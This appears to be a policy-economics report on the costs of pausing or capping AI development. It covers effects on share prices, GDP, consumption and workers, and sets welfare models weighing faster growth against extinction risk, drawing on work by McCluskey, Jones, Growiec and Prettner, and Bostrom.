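He would leave the robot cap out of the main agreement and negotiate it a year or two later. The cap is partly meant to prevent robots from quickly rebuilding chip factories if the agreement collapsed, but he considers that danger small at first. The cap would also come too late to protect workers from a sudden loss of jobs, which he expects around 2031. He reads one of the scenario's supplements as already planning for a similar delay, so he may disagree with the AI Futures Project more about the cap's cost than its timing.

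### Limiting compute instead of research

*Plan A* slows AI mainly by restricting research, while compute keeps growing fast. Larsen (2026), a co-author, suggests in *Plan A* a version that would limit compute instead. It would be easier to enforce and would leave fewer chips available for a sudden race if the agreement failed. Larsen reports the team's estimate that a tenfold cut in compute would make the takeoff about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. An 18-month takeoff would then last about nine years.

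A limit on total compute could also affect consumer products. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that Plan A might require permits for consumer chips if production of those chips nearly doubled. Manufacturers could avoid the permits by redesigning the chips so that nobody could train AI on them. The cap would then cost no more than the redesign plus whatever buyers lost from being unable to train AI on the chips.

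Limiting compute would cost AI customers more than limiting research would. A research limit delays better models but lets people use existing ones as much as they can afford. If a compute limit also left customers with a tenth of the chips, Gan's formula implies that services from the same models would lose 68 percent of their value, on top of the loss from waiting longer for better ones.

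## Losses to AI companies, chipmakers and stock markets

A pause would probably lower AI companies' share prices within days, long before it visibly affected GDP. Shareholders' losses are easier to observe than lost growth, but they are not a measure of it.

### A two-year pause from 2028

Peter McCluskey, who criticized Plan A's robot cap, published the most detailed estimate on his blog, Bayesian Investor, in May 2026. He modeled how a two-year international pause would affect share prices, partly because he was concerned about his own investments.

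In McCluskey's scenario, governments decide in late 2027 that AI is slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. From the start of 2028, an international agency restricts every data centre above a threshold set at roughly the level of the best AI released in 2026. He does not specify the rules further, but he assumes that they slow progress in AI capability to a fifth of its unrestricted speed and slow other high-performance computing by 15 percent.

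Developers respond by cutting training spending by 90 percent. The chips they no longer need become cheaper to rent, so customers buy more inference, which offsets part of the loss. Revenue in the fast-growing part of the AI industry still falls 2 percent in 2028, to $911 billion. Without the pause, it would have risen 63 percent to $1.52 trillion.

Interest rates in 2029 are about 7 percent instead of 11 because growth is slower and companies need less capital for AI. At the lower rate, a dollar of profit ten years away is worth 51 cents today instead of 35, which reduces the fall in every company's value.

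Investors then reprice shares to match the new outlook for growth and interest rates. McCluskey adds a brief panic, in which investors become warier of risk and lenders demand more cash from people who bought shares with borrowed money.

| | Value before the pause | Immediate fall | Fall after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | 56 percent | 50 percent |
| Large cloud companies | $22 trillion | 34 percent | 24 percent |
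| Frontier laboratories | $3 trillion | 69 percent | 64 percent |
| Companies selling AI applications | $4 trillion | 44 percent | 34 percent |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | 12 percent | 0.6 percent |
| Whole S&P 500 | $72 trillion | 27.8 percent | 17.6 percent |

The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large American companies. Companies outside AI recover almost completely within a year, and AI companies account for 98 percent of the loss that remains. Frontier laboratories do worst because their value depends most on models they have not yet built. The large cloud companies lose less because they have other businesses and can rent their chips to customers for inference.

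### Why a short pause costs shareholders almost as much as a long one

McCluskey changed his assumptions one at a time to see how far the immediate fall in the index depended on each.

| Assumption | Range | Fall in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to economic growth | Low to high | 22.5 to 31.8 percent |
| How much of AI's near-term value needs new training runs | Low to high | 22.2 to 31.2 percent |
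| Growth in available compute | 40 to 80 percent a year | 24.1 to 30.8 percent |
| Speed of progress that regulators allow after the pause | 75 to 30 percent of unrestricted | 24.5 to 30.3 percent |
| Length of the pause | 1 to 4 years | 27.5 to 29.6 percent |
| How many easy uses of AI remain | Few to many | 27.1 to 28.4 percent |

Making the pause four times as long adds only 2.1 percentage points to the fall because progress stays restricted after the pause in McCluskey's central case. Regulators allow half the unrestricted rate of progress from 2030 until the model ends in 2040. A one-year pause therefore means one year of near-standstill and twelve at half speed, while a four-year pause means four years of near-standstill and nine at half speed. Investors in 2028 expect a long period of regulation either way, and most of the fall in prices reflects that expectation.

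The revenue figures show the same thing.

| Year | AI revenue without a pause | AI revenue with the pause | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $1.5 trillion | $0.9 trillion | 40 percent |
| 2030 | $3.8 trillion | $1.7 trillion | 57 percent |
| 2035 | $32 trillion | $7.4 trillion | 77 percent |
| 2040 | $201 trillion | $26 trillion | 87 percent |

Before discounting, the revenue shortfall from 2028 to 2040 totals about $543 trillion. About 70 percent of it falls in the last three years and only 0.3 percent in the two years of the pause. If revenue had grown at the unrestricted rates from 2030, without catching up, the total would have been about $326 trillion. So roughly 40 percent of the lost revenue comes from slower growth after the pause.

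A pause with a credible promise of full-speed development afterwards should therefore cost shareholders less. McCluskey did not model such a pause, but the index falls 30.3, 27.8 and 24.5 percent when regulators later allow 30, 50 and 75 percent of unrestricted progress, respectively. This trend is nearly linear, and extending it to 100 percent gives a fall of about 21 percent, part of which is short-lived panic. Investors might not believe the promise, however.

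The model also assumes that investors in 2028 will expect extraordinary growth. Without a pause, its AI revenue in 2040 exceeds today's world output, and GDP growth reaches 30 percent a year. McCluskey presents this growth rate as what markets would predict in 2028, not as his own forecast. He also assumes that AI's power will surprise markets and voters, mainly in 2027, and calls this one of his most controversial assumptions. If that doesn't happen, AI shares will be worth less, and a pause will cause smaller losses.

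Some of the fall might happen even without a pause. McCluskey assumes that share prices just before the pause are not a bubble. Politis' *ECB Economists Say AI Stock Market Correction Is Likely* reported that economists writing on the European Central Bank's blog concluded that a correction in AI shares is likely, though they could not predict when. In November, the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) said that current prices depended on very ambitious expectations of AI companies' earnings. If prices were going to fall anyway, a pause would bring the loss forward, and only the extra fall would be a cost of the policy.

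### A loss larger than the whole market

The summary of McCluskey's results also gives a second, far larger figure, an "implied" loss of $840 trillion in the AI sector's market value. This cannot be right, because the four AI sectors are worth $37 trillion before the pause and shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. The same summary gives a loss of only $20 trillion for the whole index.

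The larger figure is almost exactly 7.5 times the model's $112 trillion estimate of the present value of lost revenue. It appears to result from treating that sum as one year's sales. Investors often value a company at several times its annual sales, but the $112 trillion already covers 13 years of sales, so multiplying it counts the same future sales repeatedly.

Revenue is also much larger than profit. The four AI sectors lose $15.8 trillion at once, or about 14 percent of the present value of the lost revenue. The two figures would be consistent if shareholders had expected to keep about 14 cents of each dollar of sales. The $20 trillion figure is therefore the appropriate measure of lost market value, and the $840 trillion figure does not belong in an estimate of what a pause costs.

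### Why output falls by less than share prices

Even $20 trillion is a loss of wealth, not output. *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026), a post by the economist Menzie Chinn on his blog Econbrowser, estimated that Americans lost about $3 trillion of wealth in a single week of early November 2026. The country had the same factories, chips and software at the end of that week as at the beginning. By the middle of the month, the S&P 500 was about 5 percent below its high, and Marketplace's *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending* (2026) linked investors' nervousness partly to scandals involving Nvidia's former chief executive.

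A pause would reduce companies' profits as well as investors' confidence, but part of what shareholders lost would go to customers. Suppose a cloud company rents out a chip for $3 an hour that costs $1 an hour to own and run. If a pause on training lowers the rent to $2, the company's profit halves, and its share price might too. Its customers get the same computing for $1 an hour less, so output does not fall. The economy loses output only if the chip sits idle or customers go without a better model because of the pause.

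AI companies also employ few people relative to their market value. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that seven technology companies made up a third of the S&P 500's value but less than 1 percent of American jobs, not counting Amazon's warehouse workers and drivers. McCluskey assumes that AI companies of all kinds will make up about half of the index by 2028.

How much output the economy would keep under a pause or cap depends on how easily chips, electricity, money and workers can move to other uses. Chips already in data centres can switch from training to inference almost at once, and the electricity that runs them can go to any other user. Memory factories can probably adapt too. Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026). A fall in orders for AI memory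 would probably make memory cheaper for phones and ordinary computers. A half-built data centre has few other uses, so much of the money already spent on it would be lost.

It is less clear whether other firms would invest more. Edwards (2026), in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*, reported that AI spending was masking a broad decline in other companies' spending on equipment. One possible cause is that data centres push up interest rates and equipment prices, in which case a pause would let other firms borrow and build more cheaply. The yield on ten-year US government bonds had risen above 5.3 percent by October, a level that Peck and Phillips (2026), in *AI wealth effect*, describe as rare since 2002. But if other firms are cutting back because they expect weak sales, cheaper credit would do little to raise their investment, and the money that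 leaves AI would not quickly be put to another use.

The closest evidence on workers comes from the dot-com boom. In *What Happened to Workers Who Joined the Last Tech Boom?*, Matray (2026) describes research with Johan Hombert that followed skilled French workers from their first jobs. At the peak of the boom, about a quarter of skilled new entrants went into information and communication technology, up from 11 percent in 1994. Those who did earned 8 percent more at first than similar people who started elsewhere, but 7.7 percent less fifteen years later.

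Matray attributes this mainly to workers' skills losing their value, not to the crash, so the finding is weak evidence that a sudden halt would do lasting damage to AI engineers' careers. A pause might even help skills keep their value for longer by slowing changes in the technology. But the French workers had spent years in a growing industry before it shrank, and a pause could eliminate many specialised jobs at once.

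### What AI investment adds to US growth

A pause would reduce output more directly if companies stopped building data centres. Tom's Hardware reports that the five largest US technology companies may spend as much as $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, or about 2 percent of a US economy of roughly $33 trillion. If that spending stopped, American output would fall by less than this, because computing components account for as much as three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre and most of the money spent on them goes overseas. On those figures, American production makes up between a quarter and five-eighths of the spending, or 0.5 to 1.3 percent of GDP.

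Estimates of AI's effect on growth depend on whether imports are subtracted. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, found that technology investment accounted for 50.2 percent of US growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026 before subtracting imports. Federal Reserve economists found a smaller effect after subtracting them. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1 percent in the first quarter. AI investment added 0.73 percentage points to that rate, and net imports of computers and parts took away 0.45.

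The estimates for 2025 are smaller still. Tom's Hardware cites the analyst Joseph Politano, who put AI's contribution at 0.2 percentage points of the 2.2 percent growth, and Goldman Sachs' chief economist, who called it basically zero. Fortune (2026) reported that Pantheon Macroeconomics, a forecasting firm, credited AI investment with nearly a fifth of growth over the year ending in the fourth quarter.

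None of these figures is precise. Soto and colleagues point out that the national accounts have no line for AI, so economists have to count broad categories that include ordinary software and office computers. Company accounts have the same problem. Only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment was servers and networking gear at the end of 2025.

A contribution to growth measures the increase in spending, not its level. If AI investment had stayed flat in the first quarter, growth would have been about 0.7 percentage points lower. A fall in investment would lower growth by more, but only until spending settled at its new level. In *An AI Boom Reversal* (Econbrowser, 2026), Chinn expects the end of the boom to have little effect on American GDP through investment alone, as long as a dollar less investment and a dollar less imports have similar knock-on effects.

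As imports fell, the countries that make the equipment would export less. Taiwan and South Korea could therefore lose a larger share of their output than the United States, even though most of the companies buying the chips are American. *AI and the global economy* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, finds that the boom's effects on trade and wealth already differ across countries.

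### What falling share prices would do to spending

Households tend to spend less when their shares lose value, by between 1 and 3 cents a year for each dollar lost, according to most estimates. Economists at the Banque de France estimate 2.7 cents, and on that basis they attribute about half of the 2 percent growth in American consumption in 2025 to rising share prices.

The table applies three estimates to McCluskey's $20 trillion loss and to the $12.7 trillion that remains after a year.

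| Spending cut per dollar lost | At the immediate loss | At the loss after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $200 billion, or 0.6 percent of GDP | $127 billion, or 0.4 percent |
| 2.6 cents | $520 billion, or 1.6 percent | $330 billion, or 1.0 percent |
| 3 cents | $600 billion, or 1.8 percent | $380 billion, or 1.2 percent |

These are upper estimates for the United States because the calculation treats American households as owning every share, although foreigners own some.

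The 2.6-cent figure comes from Federal Reserve economists, whose work Econbrowser describes. They found that the effect of each dollar had weakened from 3.4 cents in 2000, as wealth became more concentrated. In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, Mitra and Rapach (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta find that the total response of consumption has strengthened over time. Both findings can be true because shares now make up about 31 percent of household wealth, up from 26 percent in 2000, so the same percentage fall in prices destroys more wealth. Mitra and Rapach studied falls of 25, 35 and 50 percent in the S&P 500 and projected cuts in consumption that are large by historical standards. McCluskey's immediate fall is close to their 25 percent case.

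The economist Jason Furman gives the lowest figure. He argues that the effect has been only about 1 cent since the pandemic, because consumption is not an especially high share of GDP despite huge gains in share prices. Baker (2026), in *Mysteries of the AI Bubble*, suggests that the extra spending may be hidden, because people may think of money they put into a home as spending, while the national accounts treat buying a home as investment. If so, a fall in share prices would hurt the housing market more than retailers.

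Chinn and Baker disagree about the chance of a recession, largely because they consider stock market falls of different sizes. Chinn, writing on Econbrowser, examines a loss of about $3 trillion and does not expect it to make the economy shrink, other things being equal. Baker considers a 30 percent fall that destroys $24 trillion and cuts consumption by $720 billion. He thinks this would almost certainly cause a recession if combined with a collapse in AI investment. McCluskey's pause is much closer to Baker's case, at least at first.

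The value of American households' shareholdings rose by $10.71 trillion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to Federal Reserve data reported by Peck and Phillips. The loss McCluskey estimates after a year is only about a fifth larger than that gain. Households that had not yet raised their spending to match the gain would have less spending to cut if share prices fell.

A recession of this kind reduces output because people and machines stand idle, and that loss should mostly end when demand recovers. The central bank could speed up the recovery by cutting interest rates, but debt could slow it down. The Bank of England expects large technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all bonds from financially strong companies, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). If a pause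 left borrowers unable to repay, lenders might cut credit to firms that have nothing to do with AI. If governments announced a pause well in advance, companies would have time to borrow less, although share prices would fall on the announcement.

### Export controls on chips

Existing restrictions on parts of the AI industry provide some evidence that does not depend on forecasts. The United States, for example, has limited sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Economists measure the cost of such rules to shareholders with event studies, which compare a company's share price after an announcement with the price expected from movements in the wider market.

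*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, examines American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. The suppliers lost a total of about $130 billion in market value, and their profitability, bank borrowing and employment also fell. The study covers many technologies, not only AI chips.

Nvidia's accounts give a more direct figure. In April 2025, the US government required a licence for sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use, and could not ship another $2.5 billion of chips that quarter. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter, but its total revenue still rose from $44.1 billion to $46.7 billion between the two quarters because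 demand elsewhere was growing fast.

Nvidia's quick recovery from export controls is a poor guide to how chipmakers would fare under a global pause on training, because a pause would not leave them with unrestricted customers in other countries. Export controls may be worse for shareholders in another respect, because they give Chinese chipmakers a protected market and a reason to develop rival products, while an international pause would restrict those chipmakers too. American suppliers may never win back the Chinese customers they lose to export controls.

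### Bans on new data centres

When local opposition stops a data centre, the cost depends mostly on whether the company can build somewhere else. A county that turns away a $10 billion data centre loses construction work and tax revenue. Based on the cost shares Tom's Hardware reports, up to $7.5 billion of the $10 billion would have gone on computing components, most of them imported. If the company builds in the next state instead, the country bears only the cost of the delay and of a less suitable site.

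A national moratorium would remove that option, though companies could still build abroad or put newer chips into existing buildings. It would also take time to affect compute. Soto and colleagues note that builders finish the structure before anyone installs computing equipment. If the moratorium spared projects already under way, construction would fall first and chip purchases later.

A moratorium on new data centres would make chips scarcer and raise the price of AI services, so owners of existing data centres may profit. McCluskey's pause would instead lower prices, because chips no longer used for training could be used for inference. If the moratorium left customers with half the compute they would otherwise have had, Gan's formula implies that services from the same models would be worth 29 percent less. Developers could still train better models by outbidding customers for chips.

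### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using two of its frontier models. The company had released one, Fable 5, widely that week and was offering the more advanced Mythos 5 to a few customers. According to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the order did not specify the national security concerns behind it. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and took both models offline. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, as Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported.

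The withdrawal restricted sales, as would the power to block releases that Amodei had proposed. Anthropic could keep training, so its next model was not necessarily delayed. Customers could go back to older models or buy from a competitor, and few firms would have reorganised their work around Fable 5 after only a few days of use. So even an exact measurement of the cost of those 19 days would be of little help in estimating the cost of a long pause. Anthropic also had no publicly traded shares at the time, so an event study could not measure its owners' loss directly.

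The episode is better evidence that a restriction can cost more than its wording suggests. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but it covered those living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company said it had to disable the models for all its customers to be sure of complying. An estimate that counted only foreign sales would have missed the losses from cutting off American customers.

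## Setting lost growth against the risk of catastrophe

The costs given so far are gross costs, which include what people would lose from a pause but not the value of any danger it would remove. If a pause costs $30,000 a person and lowers everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by an amount worth $50,000 a person, it has a net benefit of $20,000 a person. The main difficulty is finding a common unit for lost income and lost lives.

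### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, weighs the two directly. Charles Jones supposes that AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year for good, but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone as soon as people start using it. A planner who cares about total human welfare must either use AI now or never use it. Death counts as zero welfare, so the planner should use AI if

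(1 − *δ*) × *U*₁ > *U*₀

where *δ* is the chance of extinction, *U*₁ is welfare with AI if people survive, and *U*₀ is welfare without it. The highest acceptable risk, or cutoff, is therefore 1 − *U*₀/*U*₁.

The cutoff depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which *θ* measured earlier. The working-paper version of *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption. The table shows what a year of life is worth at higher levels of consumption, in years of today's consumption.

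| Consumption | Value of a year if *θ* = 1 | Value of a year if *θ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 6 | 6 |
| Twice today's | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 times | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 100 times | 10.6 | 6.99 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7 |

If *θ* is 2, the value of a year is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today's. Nobody can ever be more than a sixth better off than an average American is now. Jones discounts future welfare at 2 percent a year, half for mortality and half for impatience after allowing for births. Adding up all future years gives

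without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

with AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7

The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. Growing five times as fast forever raises welfare by only about 5 percent, because most of the extra income goes to people who are already very rich. The cutoff falls to 1.9 percent if *θ* is 3 and rises to 35 percent if *θ* is just above 1. Jones (2025) asks in a set of slides whether entrepreneurs accept so much risk because they are not very risk-averse.

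At a *θ* of 2, the loss of welfare from a delay hardly compounds, even though the loss of GDP does. This weakens the argument that a delay must be enormously expensive because growth compounds.

Poorer people have more to gain. By the same equations, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a risk of up to 10 percent, and someone who consumes a quarter as much should accept 21 percent. A cutoff calculated for Americans may therefore be far too strict for people in poor countries.

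### What longer lives change

AI might also cure diseases. Jones considers a case in which it cuts the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100.

| *θ* | Growth of 10 percent | Growth of 10 percent and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 percent | 57 percent | 93 percent | 95 percent |
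| 2 | 4.9 percent | 29 percent | 7.1 percent | 30 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 27 percent | 2.6 percent | 27 percent |

A planner with a *θ* of 2 values doubling lifespans far more than infinite wealth. Extra income loses value as people get richer, but an extra year of life is still worth at least six years of today's consumption. Extinction takes away years of life, so longer lives directly offset that loss.

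Giving more weight to the distant future lowers the cutoff if AI only makes people richer, but raises it if AI also lengthens lives. In the first case, the cutoff falls towards zero as the discount rate does, because extinction would destroy a long future that would have been good anyway. In the second, the cutoff can exceed 90 percent, partly because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed. Lower mortality then makes the population grow faster forever, and the planner counts every additional person as a gain. Someone who does not value a larger population for its own sake would set a lower cutoff.

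### What a year's delay has to achieve

A choice between developing AI now and never developing it is a poor model of a pause. Jones acknowledges in his conclusion that it may be best to delay AI until people can make it safer, but he does not calculate how long the delay should last.

His equations can be extended to a one-year delay during which the economy keeps growing at 2 percent. If *θ* is 2 and AI affects only growth, the delay lowers total welfare by 0.19 percent. With a starting risk of 1 percent, waiting is worthwhile if a year of safety work cuts the risk to 0.82 percent or less. If AI would also halve mortality, the delay lowers welfare by 0.64 percent, and the risk has to fall to 0.36 percent or less for waiting to be worthwhile. So the net effect of a pause depends heavily on whether it delays medical progress as well as growth.

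### The price of a 1 percent risk

Governments put a price on small risks of death when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. If each of 1,000 people would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses $10 million, in line with the values US agencies use. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the annual US GDP per head of about $85,000.

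Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Americans responded by cutting back economic activity, giving up nearly 4 percent of GDP. He claims only that people will make large sacrifices to avoid a risk of that size, not that this was the right amount.

The table shows how many percentage points a restriction would have to take off people's risk to cover costs calculated earlier, if each point is worth $100,000.

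| Restriction | Cost in years of GDP | Fall in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year pause, then faster growth until output catches up | 0.12 | 0.1 points |
| One-year delay on Sytsma's median path | 0.35 | 0.3 points |
| Two-year pause, then growth of 4 percent | 0.83 | 0.7 points |
| No AI agents until 2045 | 2.5 | 2.1 points |
| Two-year pause that becomes a permanent cap | 4.1 | 3.5 points |
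| One-year delay before 20 years of 15.4 percent growth | 4.8 | 4.1 points |

The cost estimates use different discount rates, so small differences between rows mean little. The last row probably overstates the fall in risk needed, because most of the lost income would have gone to people much richer than today's Americans. All the rows leave out future generations, whose interests would strengthen the case for safety.

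If the risk is 5 percent, the lower of the survey medians mentioned earlier, a one-year delay on Sytsma's median path has to remove about a sixteenth of that risk to break even. Gan's safety pause would remove far more, but only if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. If nobody learned how to make AI safer during a pause, its net cost would be close to its gross cost.

### Why a case for spending is not a case for a pause

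Jones uses the value of life to calculate how much a country should spend on making AI safer. In his baseline, the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent over ten years, safety work can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the best amount averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is zero in a third of the simulations, where the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. According to Gilson (2026), Jones recommends spending at least 1 percent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

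The larger percentages appear to be too high even at Jones's own value of life. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP reduces the risk by 0.25 percentage points. That reduction is worth $25,000 a person but costs $85,000 a person. The model seems to use units of ten years' income for spending but one year's income for the value of life. This mismatch makes lives look ten times too valuable relative to the money spent. With matching units, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero.

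A simpler estimate in the same paper still supports a large increase. Jones considers it plausible that raising safety spending by 1 percent would cut the risk by at least 0.01 percent of its level. In that case, optimal spending totals at least 0.01 × 1 percent × $10 million, or $1,000 a person. For the United States, that is about $35 billion a year for ten years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) cites an estimate that about $50 million went to reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. Spending has risen since, but Jones's figure is hundreds of times the 2020 amount.

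None of this shows that a pause is worthwhile. Jones assumes that AI will arrive anyway, so the country in his model pays for safety research and still gets all of AI's benefits, whereas a pause would give up some of them. The $100,000 is also only the most that people should pay for a given fall in risk. If safety research can achieve the same fall for $1,000, a pause that costs $30,000 is a poor choice. The case for a pause is stronger if safety researchers need time more than money, for example because each experiment depends on the results of the last.

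Companies may also spend too little on safety without a rule. Jones told Gilson that AI laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each keeps racing because slowing down alone would not stop the others. He suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. The tax would also slow AI somewhat, but companies could still develop it.

### Why one model puts the limit at 0.28 percent

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a much stricter conclusion. Their planner also chooses whether to develop transformative AI, which they define as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. In their main case, the planner should refuse if the chance of immediate extinction is above 0.28 percent. (One passage of the paper misprints this as 0.0028 percent.)

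The result follows from these assumptions:

- Output grows 30 percent a year forever with AI and 1.75 percent without it.
- The planner discounts future welfare at 3 percent a year, and *θ* is 1.5.
- Extinction happens at once or not at all, and death counts as zero.
- AI does not lengthen lives.
- The planner cannot wait for AI to become safer.
- People today already consume tens of thousands of times the minimum needed to live.

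The last assumption has the largest effect, although Growiec and Prettner barely discuss it. They measure welfare as 2 × (1 − 1/√*C*), where *C* is consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level. They do not state today's value of *C*, but their published cutoffs imply that it is about 47,000. An American consumes roughly $47,000 a year, so subsistence in the model is in effect one dollar a year.

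At that starting point, people already have 99.5 percent of the highest possible welfare, so even infinite growth could not justify a risk of catastrophe above about 0.36 percent. The model also implies that a year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption, or roughly $20 million, while Jones's model values it at six times a year's consumption.

If a year of life is instead worth six times consumption and everything else stays the same, the cutoff rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Jones's cutoff at a *θ* of 2 is below 16 percent mainly because a higher *θ* makes extra income less valuable. The 0.28 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous AI would have to be before a pause made sense.

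Growiec and Prettner also find that their planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after an AI takeover. With a *θ* of 1, the planner would accept up to a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction, or about 59 percent if a year of life were worth six times consumption. Both figures support Jones's finding that a low *θ* can justify very large gambles.

### Adding pauses to Jones's model

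Jones also has a simpler model in which people can switch AI on and later switch it off. The best time to switch it off is when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual extinction risk. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk, that value starts at 6 and has to reach 10. If *θ* is 1, this takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and the total extinction risk is 33 percent. If *θ* is 2, it takes 4.5 years and the total risk is 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent, people should never switch AI on.

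In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Houlden (2024) adds two features to this model: the economy grows 2 percent a year while AI is off, and people can pause before they switch it on. Growth without AI makes running AI less attractive, and in one case it shortens the best running time from 37 years to 15.

Houlden first tests a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, assuming AI raises growth to 30 percent. In most cases the pause lowers welfare, by up to about 0.4 percent. It raises welfare only if extra income keeps much of its value and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9 percent. The largest gain is 3.27 percent.

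Cautious planners gain least from a pause because they use AI so little. By Jones's rule, a planner with a *θ* of 2 would run this AI for about five years, at a total risk of about 5 percent, so cutting the annual risk by a tenth lowers that total by only half a percentage point. A planner with a *θ* of 1 would run it for 80 years, until people were 26 billion times richer, and would face far more risk in total. The model is a weak guide to real pauses because it assumes the planner can switch the AI off, and nobody could count on doing that with a system that runs the economy.

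Houlden then lets the planner choose how long to pause, with the annual risk falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. The original results include pauses of 5 and 13 years, but in many cases it was best not to pause. In August 2025, Houlden added a correction because the code had sometimes stopped at an answer that was better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing was best in cases the original table had missed, so that table is no longer good evidence that pauses are rarely worthwhile.

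### The deaths that delay would cause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known case that delaying superintelligence would lead to more deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing.

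Bostrom assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live, and that with successful superintelligence they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *p* is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any *p* below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, *p* would have to be below 33 percent.

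He then allows for waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Some people die during each year of waiting, so people should keep waiting while the yearly fall in risk exceeds the share of people who die each year multiplied by the chance that a launch would succeed. The table gives the best delays from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assuming safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year.

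| Risk if launched now | No discounting | 3 percent discount rate | 3 percent discount rate, and life becomes twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | None | None | None |
| 20 percent | 8 months | 2.6 years | None |
| 50 percent | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 80 percent | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years |

Faster safety research can shorten the best delay before launch. If research removes half the remaining risk each year, the best delay at a starting risk of 80 percent falls from 13.8 years to 4.6, because the work is finished sooner. Very slow research also favours an early launch in most cases, because waiting reduces the risk only slightly.

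These delays are probably too short, because Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die in the first few years. He converts a remaining life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year. The actual rate is less than 0.8 percent, based on 170,000 deaths a day among about 8.2 billion people, because most people alive today are young enough to survive a short delay. Using the actual rate in his formula, without discounting, lengthens the best delay for a 20 percent risk from 8 months to about 11 years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the death rate of today's population would rise as it aged.

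The number of deaths also depends on how long a pause delays cures, which may be less than the length of the pause. A pause causes fewer deaths if developers catch up quickly afterwards, or if medical researchers can keep using existing models.

Bostrom favours developing AI quickly until a system is ready to launch, then waiting, often for months or a few years. He expects safety research to progress fastest at that stage, because developers can test the system and use it to help with the research. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On this view, a halt to training now would improve safety less than the same halt later.

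He also lists ways a pause could backfire. An early pause might seem pointless and make people unwilling to accept a later one. An exemption for national security might push AI work into the military. A temporary pause might turn into a permanent ban, and then the 40-year life expectancy would never improve.

In a reply titled *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, and Bostrom's own earlier work gave those generations great weight. Bostrom showed in a 2003 paper that even a very long delay can be worthwhile for their sake if it lowers the risk of extinction.

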